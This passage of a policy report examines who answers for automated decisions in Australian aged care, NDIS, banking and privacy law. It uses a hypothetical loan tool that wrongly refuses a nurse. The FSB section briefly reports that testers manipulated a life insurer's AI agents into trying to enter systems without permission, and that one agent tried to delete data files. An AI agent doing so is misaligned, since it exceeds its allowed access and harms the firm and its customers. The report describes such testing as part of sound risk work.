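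An override can preserve most of the benefit of a formula. The Ombudsman recommended letting assessment delegates, the officials who exercise the department's decision-making power, replace the tool's result only if it was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department could require written reasons and investigate any office that overrode the tool far more often than the others. The records would also help it improve the formula, because repeated overrides for patients with the same disease would be easy to notice.

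The department only noted this recommendation. It pointed instead to an escalation process for complex cases, in which assessors can change the tool's inputs but the algorithm still sets the funding. Assessors could be tempted to adjust the answers until the tool produces the funding level they think is right, which would make the department's data less reliable. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the process "a sensible approach" but wanted more detail on appeals. The government also expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year.

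Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced a bill to restore a broader override. The bill would let qualified assessors vary the result, require notices to explain how the department used the tool, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. A campaigner's petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, states that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the lower house.

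### Computer-generated budgets for disability support

The government has planned something similar for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Chaney, relying on press reports in March 2026, says a human would assess the participant and a program would then calculate the support package. As in aged care, neither the assessor nor an internal reviewer could override the result.

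The limits would also apply to the independent Administrative Review Tribunal, which can normally reconsider a government decision on its merits. By Chaney's account, in an NDIS case it could only send the person back for another assessment and another run through the program. Even if the tribunal were convinced that a budget was far too low, it could not set a higher one. Losing this power would be more serious than losing the assessor's override, because participants go to the tribunal when the agency will not admit a mistake.

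The argument for consistency applies to the NDIS too, but disabilities vary greatly, and a formula may struggle with uncommon combinations. Chaney would let external reviewers remake high-risk decisions by hand. Most people would still be assessed by the formula, but unusual cases could get a human decision.

### Whether the AI policy reaches a rules-based tool

The AI policy applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* adopts the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition, in which an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The health department says the aged care tool is not AI because it follows a rule-based process set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025. The audit office also describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm. On the most natural reading, a program that applies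 a fixed scoring formula does not infer how to produce its result, so the policy does not cover it.

The aged care tool could arguably count as AI under the policy. ASIC uses the same definition and considers it broad enough to include systems that people do not commonly think of as AI. If the tool did count, it would easily meet the policy's other criteria, since it uses sensitive health information and materially influences administrative decisions. It is less clear whether the NDIS program will use fixed rules or AI. Chaney thinks that most automated decision-making in government does not involve AI. Robodebt did not, so it would have fallen outside the policy.

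It is hard to see why the technique should matter so much. An older person who gets too little care is just as badly off whether the program used a formula or machine learning. A fixed formula is easier to publish and check than a machine-learning model, but this did not help applicants much while the department withheld the details.

If the policy did apply, the department would have to name an owner for the tool, assess its impact and monitor its results. If the tool were rated high-risk, a board or senior executive would also have to govern it and would receive a report at least once a year on how well it was working. An owner who compared results by diagnosis might have noticed the problem with motor neurone disease before patients and their families complained.

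But the owner could not let assessors override the tool's result, because the law does not allow it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Preparedness and operations* includes the principle that public servants need to be able to "explain, justify and take ownership of" decisions they make using AI. An aged care assessor can do this for the answers she enters, but not for a funding level she thinks is wrong and cannot change.

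Chaney's proposed law would set two separate requirements for high-risk systems, whether or not they use AI. One person would have to answer for how the system works, and someone would have to check individual decisions and have the power to change them. The department could meet the first requirement by adding a name to a register, but it could not meet the second until Parliament amended the aged care legislation.

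## Australia's Financial Accountability Regime

The *Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023* requires banks, insurers and superannuation funds to name senior people who answer for their operations, and gives those people duties of their own. Federal Parliament passed it four years after a royal commission into misconduct in the finance industry recommended extending an earlier regime for bank executives. The Act does not mention AI, but it covers everything a bank does, including its use of an AI tool for loans.

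### Which firms and people the Act covers

The regime has applied to banks and other deposit-taking institutions since 15 March 2024, and to insurers and superannuation trustees since 15 March 2025, according to APRA's *Financial Accountability Regime (FAR)*. It also covers some holding companies and any subsidiary with a substantial effect on the firm. It does not cover other holders of a financial services or credit licence, so an independent online lender could use the same tool to refuse the nurse without having to register anyone.

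An accountable person is a senior executive or director registered under the regime. Someone meets the general test if their position gives them "actual or effective senior executive responsibility" for the firm or a significant part of its operations. Rules made by the minister add every board member and anyone with senior executive responsibility for one of 12 listed matters. *FAR implementation* (Hilder, Doherty and colleagues, 2024) sets out the list, which includes overall risk controls, information management, compliance, dispute resolution and breach reporting, but not AI. Bright Law's *Financial Accountability Regime Minister Rules registered* points out that a person's job title is irrelevant to whether they have one of these responsibilities.

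Carrying out a function does not by itself make someone an accountable person. The executive in charge of the bank's lending rules is probably an accountable person, but the case reviewer who confirms the refusals is not. This spares a junior employee from sanctions for a system they did not choose. It also means the Act sets no direct standard for what the reviewer must know or be able to do.

Registering someone is largely a formality. The firm declares that the person is suitable, and the regulators must register them within 21 days if the application is complete. APRA and ASIC's *Financial Accountability Regime* (2026), their guidance to firms, confirms that the regulators do not approve applications. An executive can therefore take charge of a bank's credit models without anyone outside the bank checking that the executive understands them.

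The firm must also ensure that the responsibilities of its accountable persons together cover all parts of its operations, so a bank cannot lawfully run a loan tool that no senior person is responsible for. According to the guidance, the firm can decide how many people to register, but registering many less senior staff may dilute accountability, and registering too few may concentrate it on executives who do not really run the business.

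### Statements, maps and key functions

Larger firms must put these arrangements in writing and send them to the regulators. The threshold is total assets of more than $20 billion for banks, $30 billion for superannuation trustees, $10 billion for general and life insurers, and $3 billion for private health insurers. If one firm in a corporate group is over its threshold, the requirement applies to every regulated firm in the group.

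Each accountable person at such a firm needs an accountability statement, which describes their responsibilities and the operations they manage or control. They sign it to confirm that it is accurate and that they understand their duties. The firm also submits an accountability map, which lists all its accountable persons, their reporting lines and who holds each responsibility.

Firms have 30 days to report a material change to either document. APRA and ASIC would probably treat changing "ensure" to "oversight" in someone's responsibilities as material. An executive who must ensure that a loan tool works properly has greater responsibility than one who oversees it. The guidance also requires statements to reflect who is accountable in practice.

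Star, Doherty and colleagues (2026) argue in *FAR is live* that most accountability maps do not yet reflect the use of AI, because firms drew them up assuming that people made the decisions. Their law firm, MinterEllison, advises companies on the regime, and they do not say how many maps they examined. The claim is still plausible, because banks had to prepare for a regime that began in March 2024, before many of them used generative AI widely.

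Until November 2026, firms also had to tell the regulators which accountable persons were in charge of certain key functions. APRA and ASIC's *Financial Accountability Regime (Information for register) Regulator Rules 2024* (2024) listed these functions for the official register. Banks had 17, including credit risk, data, technology and the treatment of customers in hardship. The list gave the regulators a quick way to find the person in charge of each one, but it did not create new duties for executives.

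### What counts as reasonable steps

Under the Act, an accountable person must:

- be honest, and carry out the role with proper skill, care and diligence;
- be open and cooperative with the regulators, and deal with them constructively;
- take reasonable steps to prevent harm to the firm's prudential standing or reputation, which concern its financial soundness;
- take reasonable steps to prevent the firm from materially breaching certain finance laws.

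An executive can meet all of these duties even if a tool they are responsible for makes wrong decisions about some customers. The finance laws covered by the fourth duty include those on banking, consumer credit and financial services, but not the Privacy Act or anti-discrimination law. If the tool misused personal information, the executive might have shown too little care, but the fourth duty would apply only if the bank had also broken one of the listed laws.

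The nurse is also in a weak position, because responsible lending rules mainly protect people from loans they cannot afford, and the bank has not lent her anything. Lenders also have a general duty to act efficiently, honestly and fairly, which they might breach by wrongly refusing shift workers as a group. A single mistaken refusal would probably not be a material breach.

Section 22 sets out what reasonable steps include:

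- appropriate governance, control and risk management;
- safeguards against inappropriate delegations of responsibility;
- appropriate procedures for identifying and fixing problems;
- appropriate action in response to actual or suspected non-compliance.

This is a minimum, and a regulator may expect more. The Act does not define "appropriate", so it sets no maximum error rate for a model and no minimum time for reviewing a file. This flexibility is useful because a rule written in 2023 about a particular kind of software might already be obsolete. But it also means an executive can't know in advance how much checking is enough.

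Under the delegation safeguard, executives can give work to others but must guard against giving it to someone who cannot do it properly. Star and colleagues apply the same idea to AI, arguing that accountable persons cannot defer to an algorithm without robust checks and continuing monitoring. This is sensible advice, although section 22 concerns delegating "responsibility", which software cannot hold. An executive who left a model unchecked would probably still fail the requirement for appropriate control.

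The bank in the loan example has more obvious problems with how it delegates to people. Its reviewer has about two minutes per file and no power to reverse a refusal. Only the supplier can change the cut-off score, even though it has no duties under the Act.

Star and colleagues suggest that a person might approve each decision when the effects are serious or hard to reverse. When decisions are numerous and less important, they suggest that the person might instead monitor the system and intervene if necessary. Loan refusals do not fit neatly into either category, because the bank makes 1,000 a week but one refusal may matter a great deal to the applicant.

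### What a person and a firm risk

APRA and ASIC can disqualify an accountable person without going to court if the person has failed in their duties and the failure is serious enough to justify it. They can exclude the person from one firm or from every firm in the regime, for as long as they consider appropriate. For someone whose career is in banking, this is probably the most serious sanction. The person can respond before the decision and seek review afterwards from the Administrative Review Tribunal, under the current version of the Act.

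The regime also puts bonuses at risk. A firm must generally hold back at least 40% of an accountable person's variable pay for at least four years, and its pay policy must require it to reduce variable pay in proportion to any failure, to zero if necessary. The deferral rule does not apply if the amount to be held back is less than $50,000, which exempts bonuses below $125,000.

Deferring part of executives' variable pay is useful for AI decisions because a bank may take years to discover that its tool refuses good customers. However, the firm ordinarily decides whether its executive has failed and how much pay to deduct. It must notify the regulators when it cuts pay or has reasonable grounds to believe that an accountable person has breached their duties.

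A firm that breaches its obligations faces a civil penalty, which a court can impose without a criminal conviction. The maximum is the greatest of:

- 50,000 penalty units, the standard amounts in which federal law expresses fines;
- three times the benefit the firm gained or the loss it avoided, if the court can work this out;
- 10% of annual turnover, up to 2.5 million penalty units.

Accountable persons face no civil penalty for breaching their own duties. Clayton Utz's *The Financial Accountability Regime is finally here* describes extended debate over individual civil liability before Parliament passed the law without such a penalty. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Financial Accountability Regime roadmap for future governance reforms* also notes that the law imposes no direct personal liability.

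An individual can still face a civil penalty indirectly, because the Act prohibits anyone from aiding or inducing a firm's contravention, or being "knowingly concerned" in it. The maximum penalty for an individual is 5,000 penalty units or three times the benefit, whichever is greater. An executive who knew the bank was breaking the law and helped it continue could be liable, but it would be much harder to fine one who never asked how the tool worked.

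This partly recreates the problem investigators had with Robodebt, of proving what officials knew. Failing to take reasonable steps is enough for an executive to be disqualified or have their pay cut. The Act also makes some conduct by individuals a criminal offence, such as refusing to give the regulators information they have properly requested.

As well as punishing people, the regulators can direct a firm to change its systems or business practices if they have reasonable grounds to believe that it has breached the Act or is likely to. The firm has the power to comply regardless of its contracts, so the bank's agreement with its supplier would not be a valid excuse. The regulators can also order a firm to reassign a responsibility if the existing arrangement creates a prudential risk or a risk of serious, systemic breaches.

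None of this gives the nurse a right to compensation. The Act expressly does not create new grounds for suing anyone, so she would have to rely on another law or the bank's complaints process.

By early December 2026, no penalty or disqualification under the regime appears to have become public, over AI or anything else. Gilbert + Tobin's *FAR horizon evaluating enforcement measures* discusses what regulators could do, drawing on the earlier banking regime. The regulators may have dealt with some breaches privately, through ordinary supervision. They can also make a direction secret to protect depositors or financial stability, and anyone who unlawfully reveals it faces up to two years in prison. Without a public case, nobody can be sure what a court would accept as reasonable steps to control an AI system.

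### Who would answer for the loan tool

A bank with $40 billion in assets must submit an accountability map, but the system owner in its AI register is not necessarily an accountable person. If the owner is a manager two levels below the head of retail banking, they are probably too junior, and someone above them is accountable under the Act.

The answer depends on how the bank actually divides its work, but several executives could be involved.

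| Part of the tool | Executive who could answer for it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its cut-off score | Chief risk officer | In charge of risk controls and how the bank assesses credit |
| Applicants' data | Chief information officer | In charge of information management |
| The supplier | Chief operating officer | In charge of operations, including risks from service providers |
| The loans and refusals that result | Head of retail banking | Runs the lending business |

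If the chief risk officer and the head of retail banking were both responsible for the cut-off score, each would owe the same duties under section 21 as if they were solely responsible. The federal government's AI policy lets agencies split ownership of a system but has no comparable rule.

This protection works only when executives have the same responsibility, and they may dispute whether they do. APRA and ASIC give an example in which three executives deal with operational risk but have different responsibilities. The chief executive keeps the firm within the board's limits, the chief risk officer maintains the framework, and a third executive manages the risks in particular products.

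Responsibility for how the tool treats shift workers could easily fall into such a gap. The chief risk officer might see the problem as one of payroll data, the chief information officer might see it as a fault in the model, and the head of retail banking might assume that both had checked. The bank would be at fault if it had left part of its operations without an accountable executive. But if every part had been formally assigned, a regulator would still have to work out which executive should have noticed the problem.

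### An owner on the map and an owner who can stop the tool

Suppose the bank's accountability map names the head of retail banking as responsible for automated lending, so a regulator knows whom to call. But in the bank described earlier, only a committee can suspend the tool, and the executive does not sit on that committee. If the executive has signed a statement claiming control over automated lending, that statement may well be inaccurate. Because the Act covers actual or effective responsibility, the regulators might reasonably ask whether senior members of the committee should also answer for the tool.

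An executive does not necessarily need the power to stop the tool without a committee's approval. A committee may be better placed to consider how assessing every loan by hand would affect applicants. An executive who promptly took evidence of wrongful refusals to the committee and pressed for a decision might have taken reasonable steps. But if the committee met only once a quarter and had no emergency procedure, the tool could refuse another 13,000 applications before anyone decided.

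To show control, the executive could produce written authority to suspend the tool, a contract that obliges the supplier to suspend it when instructed, and the record of a test in which the supplier did so. To show that delegation was appropriate, they would need evidence that they had checked the reviewers' workload and power to reverse refusals, and had corrected any inadequacy in either. Star and colleagues also recommend inventories of models, test results, records of decisions and rights to audit suppliers.

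The most persuasive records would probably come from a time when something went wrong. Suppose a complaints report on 3 March shows a cluster of nurses who were refused loans. By 10 March, at the executive's request, experienced lenders have rechecked 200 refused files and found that 60 applicants should have got their loans. The next day the executive takes applicants with irregular pay out of the automated process, and staff begin contacting those the bank has already refused. These records would show that the executive had a way of finding problems and acted on them.

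At another bank with an identical accountability map, the executive forwards the same report to the supplier and hears nothing until June. Even if the supplier's reply shows that the tool was accurate, it would not establish that the executive took reasonable steps in the meantime.

### The 2026 cuts to the regime's paperwork

On 16 June 2026, the regulators announced plans to reduce reporting under the regime. ASIC listed three changes: dropping the key functions, raising the threshold for reporting changes in accountability, and no longer requiring maps to show who reports to each accountable person. APRA's *Consultation on streamlining FAR administration* (2026), a letter dated 31 August, formally proposed only the first and third.

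The regulators planned to start in early 2027 but acted sooner. Martin (2026), in *APRA and ASIC scrap two FAR reporting requirements*, reports that they removed two requirements from 13 November, evidently the two in the letter. The change affects about 4,500 accountable people.

A larger change, proposed in the 2026–27 Budget, would need legislation. According to MPA's *Regulators propose Financial Accountability Regime reforms*, firms would provide accountability statements and maps only on request and have more time to register people. APRA also wants to cut its separate checks on whether people are fit for their roles. This would end the need to submit forms for 6,000 individuals, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *APRA commences next phase of push to strengthen and streamline governance requirements* (2026).

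The regulators justified the November cuts by saying the information was useful background but not essential. APRA explained that key functions are not needed to identify accountable persons or what they are accountable for. The staff who report to an executive also change regularly, and each change could require another notice. The regulators expected the package to halve the number of map updates, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *APRA and ASIC commence consultation on streamlining FAR administration*.

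Firms and their lawyers welcomed the reforms. Simon Birmingham, who heads the Australian Banking Association, the banks' lobby group, called the plan "commonsense and practical" in the association's *ABA welcomes changes to streamline the Financial Accountability Regime* (2026). Gilbert + Tobin called it "a sensible recalibration" in *APRA and ASIC announce welcome reforms to the Financial Accountability Regime*. ASIC commissioner Kate O'Rourke told The Accountant that the reforms would reduce the burden on firms while maintaining consumer protections. They have a point, because a notice that an executive has a new deputy does very little for customers.

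But APRA and ASIC described the key functions in their guidance as a way to assess whether firms were adequately assigning accountability across their operations. They were particularly useful for systems like the loan tool, which involves credit, data, technology and an outside supplier. The regulators lose the most information about banks below the $20 billion threshold, which do not have to submit statements or maps. They can still see the broader responsibilities in the register, but they may have to ask the bank who manages its data.

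Removing the reporting lines could also hide important changes. If the bank moved the team that tests its credit models from the chief risk officer to the chief information officer, the old map might have shown that the chief risk officer had lost the people who understood the tool. The regulators evidently recognised a possible drawback, because they asked in their consultation whether the changes would weaken accountability.

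The Budget proposal carries a greater risk. When regulators already hold a signed statement, an executive can't easily claim after a failure that the tool was someone else's job. If firms hand over statements only on request, some may be tempted to alter them first. Parliament could largely prevent this by requiring firms to keep a dated copy of every signed version.

None of these changes would alter the duties, the meaning of reasonable steps or the sanctions. The entries the regulators removed in November did not record whether an executive could suspend a tool, and neither the regulators nor the government has proposed adding that information to the paperwork.

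## What APRA and ASIC found when they checked AI governance

No public case shows what counts as reasonable steps to control an AI system, so firms have to infer it largely from what the regulators criticise. ASIC examined how 23 firms governed their AI in 2023 and 2024, and APRA examined a group of large firms in late 2025. Both found that some firms were adopting AI faster than they were learning to control it.

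### ASIC's baseline

ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024) covers 624 uses of AI that were in place or in development in December 2023 at 23 licensed firms in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice. Each use affected consumers directly or indirectly. ASIC chose firms it thought likely to use AI, so its figures do not represent the whole industry.

Most of the uses (57%) were less than two years old or still in development. Fourteen firms planned to use more AI within a year, but only one appeared to have improved its governance first. ASIC also compared how much each firm used AI with how well developed its governance was.

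| | Less mature governance | More mature governance |
|---|---|---|
| Significant use of AI | 2 firms | 8 firms |
| Limited use of AI | 9 firms | 4 firms |

The two firms in the top left worried ASIC most. Both were relatively small and neither used generative AI, so a firm can get into trouble with fairly ordinary models.

One firm in the review had a credit model much like the loan tool. Its risk scores could lead the firm to refuse someone credit or lend them less. About ten months after the model went live, a senior committee received an internal report that described it as a "black box" and noted that the firm could not explain how its variables affected an applicant's score. The team had built the model with "limited understanding" of the supplier's platform. The firm used it for several more months before replacing it with a simpler one. During that time, whoever was in charge of the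 model could not have explained a refusal to the customer.

Most firms told ASIC that most of their models had a "human in the loop". Some meant that a person made each decision with the model's help. Others meant that someone reviewed only exceptions, helped train the model or tested it occasionally. A nurse with an unusual income would have a reasonable chance of reaching a person if staff made each decision, but almost none if they only tested the model occasionally.

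ASIC concluded that firms were mostly cautious and that AI generally assisted human decisions. This finding is weaker than it looks because ASIC counted a decision as non-automated if a person made a final check, and even the nominal check in the loan example would qualify. ASIC also did not test what happened to consumers. The criticisms are more convincing because several rest on the firms' own documents.

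No firm appeared to have set up a specific way for customers to contest an AI outcome. Some pointed to their ordinary complaints process, but customers are unlikely to challenge a model if they don't know the firm used one, and only ten firms had policies that mentioned telling customers about AI.

### What APRA found two years later

APRA (2026) reviewed selected large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees in late 2025 and sent its findings to every firm it regulates on 30 April 2026. It did not publish the number of firms or count how many had each weakness. The two regulators looked at different firms, so their findings cannot show whether governance improved between the reviews.

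All the firms were adopting AI, and many were testing or introducing it in work such as processing loan applications and sorting insurance claims. Their boards were keen on the benefits, but many directors were still learning enough about the technology to challenge management on the risks. They relied too heavily on suppliers' presentations and summaries. A supplier has little reason to dwell on how often its product refuses good customers, and a director who has seen only the supplier's slides may not think to ask.

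Most firms accepted that APRA's existing standards apply to AI, but few had put that into practice. APRA noticed a tendency to treat AI as "just another technology", which overlooks the risk that a model may be biased or change its behaviour. Firms were weak at monitoring models after deployment, controlling changes to them and retiring them.

They also relied on checks made at a single point in time or on a sample of cases, which APRA considers poorly suited to models that adapt and degrade. Few of the firms continuously monitored for bias or declining accuracy. If the bank tests its loan tool in March and the supplier updates the model in May, the March results provide little evidence about the refusals in June. Sampling refused files can still be useful if the bank does it often enough to notice a change.

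Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to examine AI, especially automated decisions and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. This weakness may matter more than the gaps in directors' knowledge, because a board cannot test a model itself and needs someone independent who can tell it when the system owner is wrong.

### What APRA expects and what it leaves undefined

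APRA expects boards to understand AI well enough to challenge management, and to set clear triggers for action when a system does not work as expected. It expects risk and audit teams to be able to assess AI independently. For governance, its minimum is:

- policies and reporting lines for adopting AI responsibly;
- ownership and accountability at every stage, from design to decommissioning;
- an inventory of AI tools and what the firm uses them for;
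- human involvement in high-risk decisions;
- staff training in the use, misuse and limits of AI.

Accountability commonly lapses when the people responsible for a tool move on. The executive who bought the loan tool may have changed jobs by the time it starts to go wrong, and the project team may have disbanded. Under APRA's approach, someone must still be responsible for monitoring the tool, and an inventory makes it easier to spot one that has no owner.

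Human involvement is the least developed item on the list. APRA does not define a high-risk decision. One refused loan barely affects a bank's financial soundness, which is APRA's main concern, but it is serious for the nurse. Nor does APRA specify whether the person must see the case before the decision takes effect, how much they must know or whether they must be able to override it. The bank could argue that its reviewer is "involved" in every refusal, and APRA's wording does not settle whether that is enough, though APRA might well reject the argument.

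APRA could have required that the person be able to change the outcome, while leaving open when and how they step in. There is a case for leaving those details open, because a bank may have to block a suspicious payment within seconds, while an insurer can take days over a disputed claim, and one rule on timing would suit neither.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, offers firms slightly more guidance. In June 2026 it consulted on 12 practices for adopting AI. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) links a system's need for human oversight to its importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. If a bank cannot explain a model well, it should consider a more explainable one or add compensating controls. Under this approach, a bank that used an opaque model to refuse loans would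 find it hard to justify human oversight that consisted of a quick look at the score.

The practices are voluntary. According to Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the FSB distilled them from what leading financial institutions were already doing, so they are realistic but unlikely to require much more of those institutions. The final version came out on 15 October with more on AI agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). It includes the case of a large life insurer whose testers could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files, and a person reviewing the agents' work at the end of the day would have been too late to intervene.

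The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* attributes the FSB's approach in the consultation to the limits of human review at scale. Automated monitoring could also help with the loan tool by comparing refusals by occupation every night, which the case reviewer cannot do. But someone would still have to investigate the alerts and have the authority to act on them.

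### How CPS 230 applies

In the media release accompanying its letter, APRA said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage". It bases its expectations on existing prudential standards, which are binding rules for the firms it supervises. One of these is CPS 230, which covers operational risk, including disruption to critical operations and reliance on service providers. APRA does not name CPS 230 in the letter, but in the release it lists operational risk management among the areas in which firms must meet its standards.

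The letter is guidance, so a bank would not break the law merely by departing from it. But APRA warned that it would take stronger supervisory action, and enforcement action where appropriate, against firms that fail to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity. An executive who ignored the letter would also find it harder to show they had taken reasonable steps under the Financial Accountability Regime.

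APRA expects a firm to have a credible fallback where AI supports a critical operation. If the bank in the loan example counts lending as critical, it would need staff who can still assess loans by hand. The FSB lists the loss of staff skills among the risks of AI, according to DIGIT, so even if the bank kept those staff, they might be out of practice.

The example bank's other difficulty is its supplier contract, under which it cannot change its own cut-off score. APRA expects firms to be able to understand a supplier's model, including important changes to it and problems with its performance. APRA's review found that contracts often lacked specific terms on audit rights, model updates and incident reporting, and that few firms had tested how they would replace a critical supplier.

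However, a fallback plan is mainly useful when a tool stops working, and a tool that wrongly refuses shift workers may run without interruption for years. The bank would need a trigger based on the quality of the tool's decisions, such as suspending it if experienced lenders recheck 100 refused files and find more than five good applicants. APRA's expectation of "clearly defined triggers" allows this, but APRA ties the triggers to resilience, so a bank might well set them only for outages.

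### Which executive should own the risk

APRA wrote its detailed observations to help chief risk officers, chief technology officers and chief information security officers. That list omits the head of retail banking, who would answer for decisions to approve or refuse loans. The omission is understandable because much of the letter concerns cyber attacks, but it may encourage banks to treat AI as a matter for the technology department.

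The Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute's *AI Risk Management in the Financial Services Sector* (2026) notes that firms often make technology or data executives responsible for safe and lawful AI, although other parts of the business use the systems. A chief technology officer may know that a loan tool was available 99.9% of the time but not know that nurses' pay varies with their shifts.

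The two institutes recommend that whoever is accountable for deploying AI should not be the only judge of its risks. They apply the "three lines of defence" model, which many financial firms already use. In the usual version, the business manages its own risks, a separate risk team challenges it, and internal audit checks both. For the loan tool, the head of retail banking could be accountable for the results while the chief risk officer independently tested them. But the risk team and internal audit add little if they don't know how to test a model, which is an obvious weakness given APRA's findings.

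The institutes also report answers from 27 people in financial services, who were part of a 2025 survey of 419 directors, executives and other decision-makers. Fewer than half said their organisation assessed the risks of its internal use of AI, and fewer than one in three said it had AI-specific items on its risk register. Yet 74% rated their risk management as effective for AI. These percentages are only a rough indication, because the respondents were few and mostly from larger organisations, but the mismatch is still a good reason for supervisors not to rely on firms' own assessments.

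### What ASIC wants to see in 2026

ASIC made a similar point about evidence in its *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (8 May 2026), although the letter was about cyber security rather than decisions about customers. ASIC urged boards and senior executives to support their assurances with test results, audit findings, lessons from incidents and independent validation. It said they should receive reports on whether controls work, "not just activity". The loan executive's quarterly report on volume and speed would not meet that standard.

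The two regulators also held roundtables in June and July, again mainly about cyber threats. ASIC (2026) reports that one theme was that boards need to consider, before a crisis begins, who has authority to escalate a problem. The bank's executive would benefit from the same preparation for the loan tool, since only a committee can suspend it.

In its corporate plan of 26 August, ASIC (2026) undertakes to monitor banks' growing use of AI for harm to consumers. In its media release, ASIC (2026) mentions AI in "customer-facing services" and quotes its chair, Sarah Court, as saying that AI "must not weaken accountability". The plan's wording is broad enough to include the loan tool, but a review limited to chatbots and other systems that customers deal with directly could miss it, because applicants never see it. ASIC expects most projects in the plan to take more than a year, so it may not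 have findings until late 2027 or later.

### Telling an owner from a name on a chart

Neither regulator has published a test for nominal accountability, but their questions and criticisms suggest how a supervisor could detect it. In its 2024 review, ASIC urged firms to ask who is accountable for AI, both for each model and overall, and whether those people "get the reporting they need to do their job". A firm can answer the first question from a chart, but it has to produce the reports to answer the second.

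| What a supervisor could ask | Record that would help | Problem that ASIC or APRA found |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the firm use AI? | A complete, current inventory | One firm found models missing from its register while answering ASIC |
| What does the owner know about harm to customers? | Reports on outcomes for different groups | Many firms measured results mainly against business targets |
| Who checks the supplier's claims? | The firm's own tests and independent validation | Boards relied on suppliers' presentations |
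| Could the firm manage without the supplier? | Results of an exit or substitution test | Few firms had tested a replacement |
| Who can contradict the owner? | Findings from auditors able to test the model | Many audit and risk teams lacked the skills |

ASIC also suggested that firms consider AI in their key functions when assigning accountable persons. The regulators no longer collect information on key functions, but a supervisor could still ask how a firm made those assignments.

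Two firms in ASIC's review used models to predict whether borrowers would default. When an outside supplier recalibrated one firm's scores, the firm noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing" and kept no record of the effect. The other firm noticed unexpected scores during routine weekly monitoring, investigated the cause and found that the problem had not affected any customers. Both firms could have had an equally senior owner on their charts, but only the second could show that it was monitoring its model.

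These questions test a system owner better than a case reviewer. ASIC asks whether staff at all levels have the "skills and voice" to engage with AI decisions. But neither its list of questions nor APRA's letter covers how long a reviewer has for each case, or how many of the tool's decisions the reviewer has reversed.

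## Voluntary guidance and the privacy disclosure rule for Australian organisations

A hospital, a supermarket or a property manager can use AI to make decisions about people without APRA or ASIC examining how it governs the software. The government advises such organisations to name someone accountable for each AI system, but this advice is voluntary. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require many of them to disclose that software makes or influences important decisions, but it will not require them to name anyone.

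### Whom the voluntary guidance would name

The National AI Centre, a government body that helps businesses adopt AI, sets out six practices in its *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025). Under the practice on accountability, a senior leader owns AI governance across the organisation and has enough authority and understanding to oversee every use of AI. Each system also has an owner, a specific person who is accountable for it and who should be familiar with the technology and trained in its risks.

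The centre's advice on human control is to match oversight to the stakes. Automated monitoring may be enough for a trivial use, while a person should review high-stakes decisions. Staff should be able to pause, override, roll back or shut down a system at clear points. Anyone overseeing it should know its limits, how it tends to fail and when to step in. The shorter version of the guidance, for organisations new to AI, does not cover how much time a reviewer needs.

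That version tells organisations to appoint the senior leader and build override points early, then name a person for each system and train the overseers later. A small firm that followed the guidance could therefore have a way to override its AI system for months before anyone knew when to use it.

The guidance carries no penalty, but a court might consider it when deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care. *AI ethics*, by the law firm Sibenco, calls it the principal benchmark for responsible governance. Maddocks, another law firm, cites a 2025 survey from before the guidance came out, in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI but only 29% had put responsible practices in place.

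### What became of the mandatory guardrails

The mandatory guardrails that the government abandoned in its National AI Plan would have made similar practices compulsory for high-risk uses. The law firm HSF Kramer thinks automated decisions affecting people's rights or access to services would probably have counted as high-risk.

The government kept only the voluntary version of its AI guardrails. It published ten voluntary guardrails in September 2024, and the National AI Centre condensed them into its six practices a year later. According to Sibenco, the standards that Albanese promised in July 2026 do not yet amount to a general framework for organisations that use AI.

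### Which decisions the privacy rule covers

The Australian Privacy Principles (APPs) are the Privacy Act's rules on handling personal information. One of them requires organisations to publish a privacy policy. In 2024 Parliament added APPs 1.7 to 1.9, which require extra content in that policy if three conditions are met:

- the organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it;
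- the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests;
- the program uses personal information about that person.

The program does not have to be AI. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that the OAIC's September 2026 fact sheet includes rule-based software and even spreadsheets with automated formulas. The rule would therefore have covered Robodebt, and it almost certainly covers the aged care assessment tool, which the government's AI policy probably does not cover.

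The OAIC's detailed guidelines, *Chapter 1 APP 1 open and transparent management of personal information*, treat an effect as significant if it is more than trivial and could considerably influence a person's circumstances. Effects on access to housing, credit, jobs, healthcare and aged care would generally qualify. Favourable decisions and failures to decide also count. The effect can also depend on the person. Most people could cope if a rideshare company suspended their account, but someone who relies on the service to reach medical appointments might not.

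An organisation cannot usually avoid the duty by buying the program from a supplier. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* explains that the rule applies to any decision made after the rule starts, even if the organisation collected the information earlier.

The Privacy Act has large gaps, though. PwC Legal's *Australia global data protection law overview* lists exemptions for businesses with annual turnover of $3 million or less and for private employers' handling of employee records. HopgoodGanim gives the example of an employer whose AI tool recommends bonuses for a manager to approve. If that employer is a private company, the employee records exemption may apply. The Act more clearly covers recruitment, since an applicant is not yet an employee.

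### How a decision with a human at the end can count

The OAIC announced its new resources on 30 September 2026 in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). Under its guidelines, a program's contribution is "substantially" related to a decision if it is a key factor in helping the human decide, and "directly" related if it has a direct connection with making the decision. A spreadsheet that calculates an applicant's age from her date of birth may have a direct connection with a loan decision, but would rarely be a key factor.

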